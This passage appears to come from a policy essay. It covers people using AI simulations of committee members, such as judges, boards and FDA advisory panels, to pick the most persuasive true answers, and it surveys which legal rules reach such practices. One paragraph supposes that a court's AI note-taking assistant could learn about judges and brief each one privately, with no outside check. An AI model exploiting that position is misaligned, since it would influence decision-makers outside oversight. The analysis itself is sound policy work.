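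The companies' rules on lobbying also differ. OpenAI's terms restrict lobbying in general, while Anthropic relaxed its rules in 2025 and now bans political uses that are deceptive or disruptive or that target voters. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can choose another supplier, or run a freely downloadable model on private computers, where no developer sees the requests.

### Older protections for committees

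Courts and public bodies have long had rules against improper influence. None of these rules mentions models of deliberators, but several remove opportunities that such models would help people exploit.

When deliberations are secret, AI systems have less data for modeling the deliberators. France's *Code de justice administrative* (Legifrance, 2018) makes judges' deliberations secret but requires judgments to give reasons and name the judges. Outsiders learn what the panel decided and why, but not who changed whose mind. French courts also traditionally publish no dissenting opinions, so individual votes remain hidden.

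But even when deliberations are secret, an AI assistant that takes notes for the judges can learn about the judges, and nobody outside can check how it uses that knowledge. Critch and Krueger's proposal to keep deliberation private from the AI system would prevent this.

Bans on private contact stop a party from approaching the judge or juror whose vote matters most. In the safety panel, the manufacturer could win by raising A's opinion slightly before the meeting. If it may address A only in front of B and C, it can still aim its argument at A, but B, C and an opponent can answer. These bans generally apply only to the parties and other outsiders. American judges, for example, may discuss a case with court staff, and a court could easily treat its AI assistant as staff. The assistant could then brief each judge separately, which no lawyer in the case may do.

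Lobbying registers in the United States and the European Union show which organisations lobby and on what subjects, but not whether a lobbyist tested 10,000 arguments on a simulated official and used the best one. They can still help a journalist or rival ask the right questions.

Giving all members the same papers prevents anyone from giving each of them a different reason to agree. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, this rule would also stop the sponsor who secretly gives a report to one member or to none. But it would not have protected the three heads of division, who all received the same truthful but selective study. That protection requires someone with a reason to ask what the study left out. French administrative courts provide for this by making proceedings adversarial, so each side can answer the other's case.

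A company board usually has few of these protections. Managers may call directors one by one, give them different briefings and control most of what they read, and no opposing party attends the meeting. A board could adopt some of the protections without waiting for a law. It could require that every director get the same paper, keep a list of private briefings, and give one director access to the underlying figures and the job of arguing against each large proposal.

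### A company that simulates an advisory panel

Suppose a drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is about to consult one of its advisory committees of outside experts. The company builds a digital twin of each member from past meetings, tests thousands of true answers to likely questions, and trains its presenters to use the ones that win the most simulated votes.

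Meeting transcripts have already been used to build a relatively simple model of committee members. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used the transcripts of all FDA advisory meetings from 2007 to 2020 to study how well the panels work. At these meetings, members question the company and FDA staff, then vote and explain their votes. The researchers trained a program on those explanations to judge how much each presenter's answer strengthened or weakened the case for approval. They then estimated how much evidence members needed to vote yes.

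In the model, everyone hears the same answers and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the middle member of a panel values correctly refusing a bad drug three times as much as correctly approving a good one. That member will vote yes only if the odds that the drug is safe and effective are above three to one, a probability of 75%. If the odds are two to one, the drug fails. An answer that members consider twice as likely to come from the maker of a good drug as from the maker of a bad one raises the odds to four to one, or 80%, and the drug passes. The company wants its simulation to find such an answer.

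Winning the middle vote may not be enough, because a doubtful member can keep asking questions, and if the next answer halves the odds, the drug fails again. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that most panels in effect continue until everyone is ready to stop, which makes a dissenter hard to silence. In their simulations, cutting the time for questions generally made recommendations much less accurate. That matters because the FDA fully follows its panels' advice 84% of the time and partly follows it another 10%.

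| Rule | Does it reach the company? |
|---|---|
| France's ban on profiling | No: it protects judges and court clerks, not scientific advisers |
| GDPR | Not normally for an American company and panel; yes for a European company that models named people |
| EU rules on political advertising | Probably not: they limit the targeting of online advertisements, not answers at a hearing |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | In a European version of the case, only if the company also used a manipulative or deceptive technique |
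| AI developers' policies | Perhaps, if the developer counts the work as lobbying and notices it |
| US lobbying disclosure | Probably not: it covers contacts with Congress and senior officials |
| Limits on private contact | They restrict private approaches to members, not the simulation |

The GDPR would have the most effect on the simulation itself. A European company would need a legal basis for the twins and would normally have to tell the panel members that it was processing their data, so they would at least know to be careful. But the company might have little need for data about them. Canen and Iaryczower found that members' preferences differed fairly little within a case but much more between cases. A simulation of a typical heart specialist judging this type of drug could therefore provide much of the same advice, and the GDPR would not cover it if it were built without data on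 any identifiable person.

Article 5 fits the panel better than the board in one respect, because an unsafe drug could clearly cause significant harm. The technique is harder to fit, because a true and relevant answer, given openly in reply to a question, looks like rational persuasion even if software picked it from thousands of possible answers. Hiding a dangerous side effect would be different, and federal law already makes it a crime to deliberately conceal a material fact from an agency.

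Openness helps both the company and the panel. US law generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and make their papers available, so anyone can use the transcripts to model a panel. Open meetings also let FDA staff present their own analysis and contradict the company publicly. Confidentiality would make a panel harder to simulate, but it would also weaken this protection against a misleading presentation.

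Anyone proposing to ban such simulations would have to explain how they differ from the rehearsals companies already hold. Drug makers commonly practice before mock panels of human experts, who tell them which answers fail to convince. Software can test far more answers at far lower cost, but nobody has shown that it predicts a panel better than those experts do. Short of a ban, the FDA could ask companies to disclose any simulation of its advisers, along with the relevant facts that their presenters learned to leave out.
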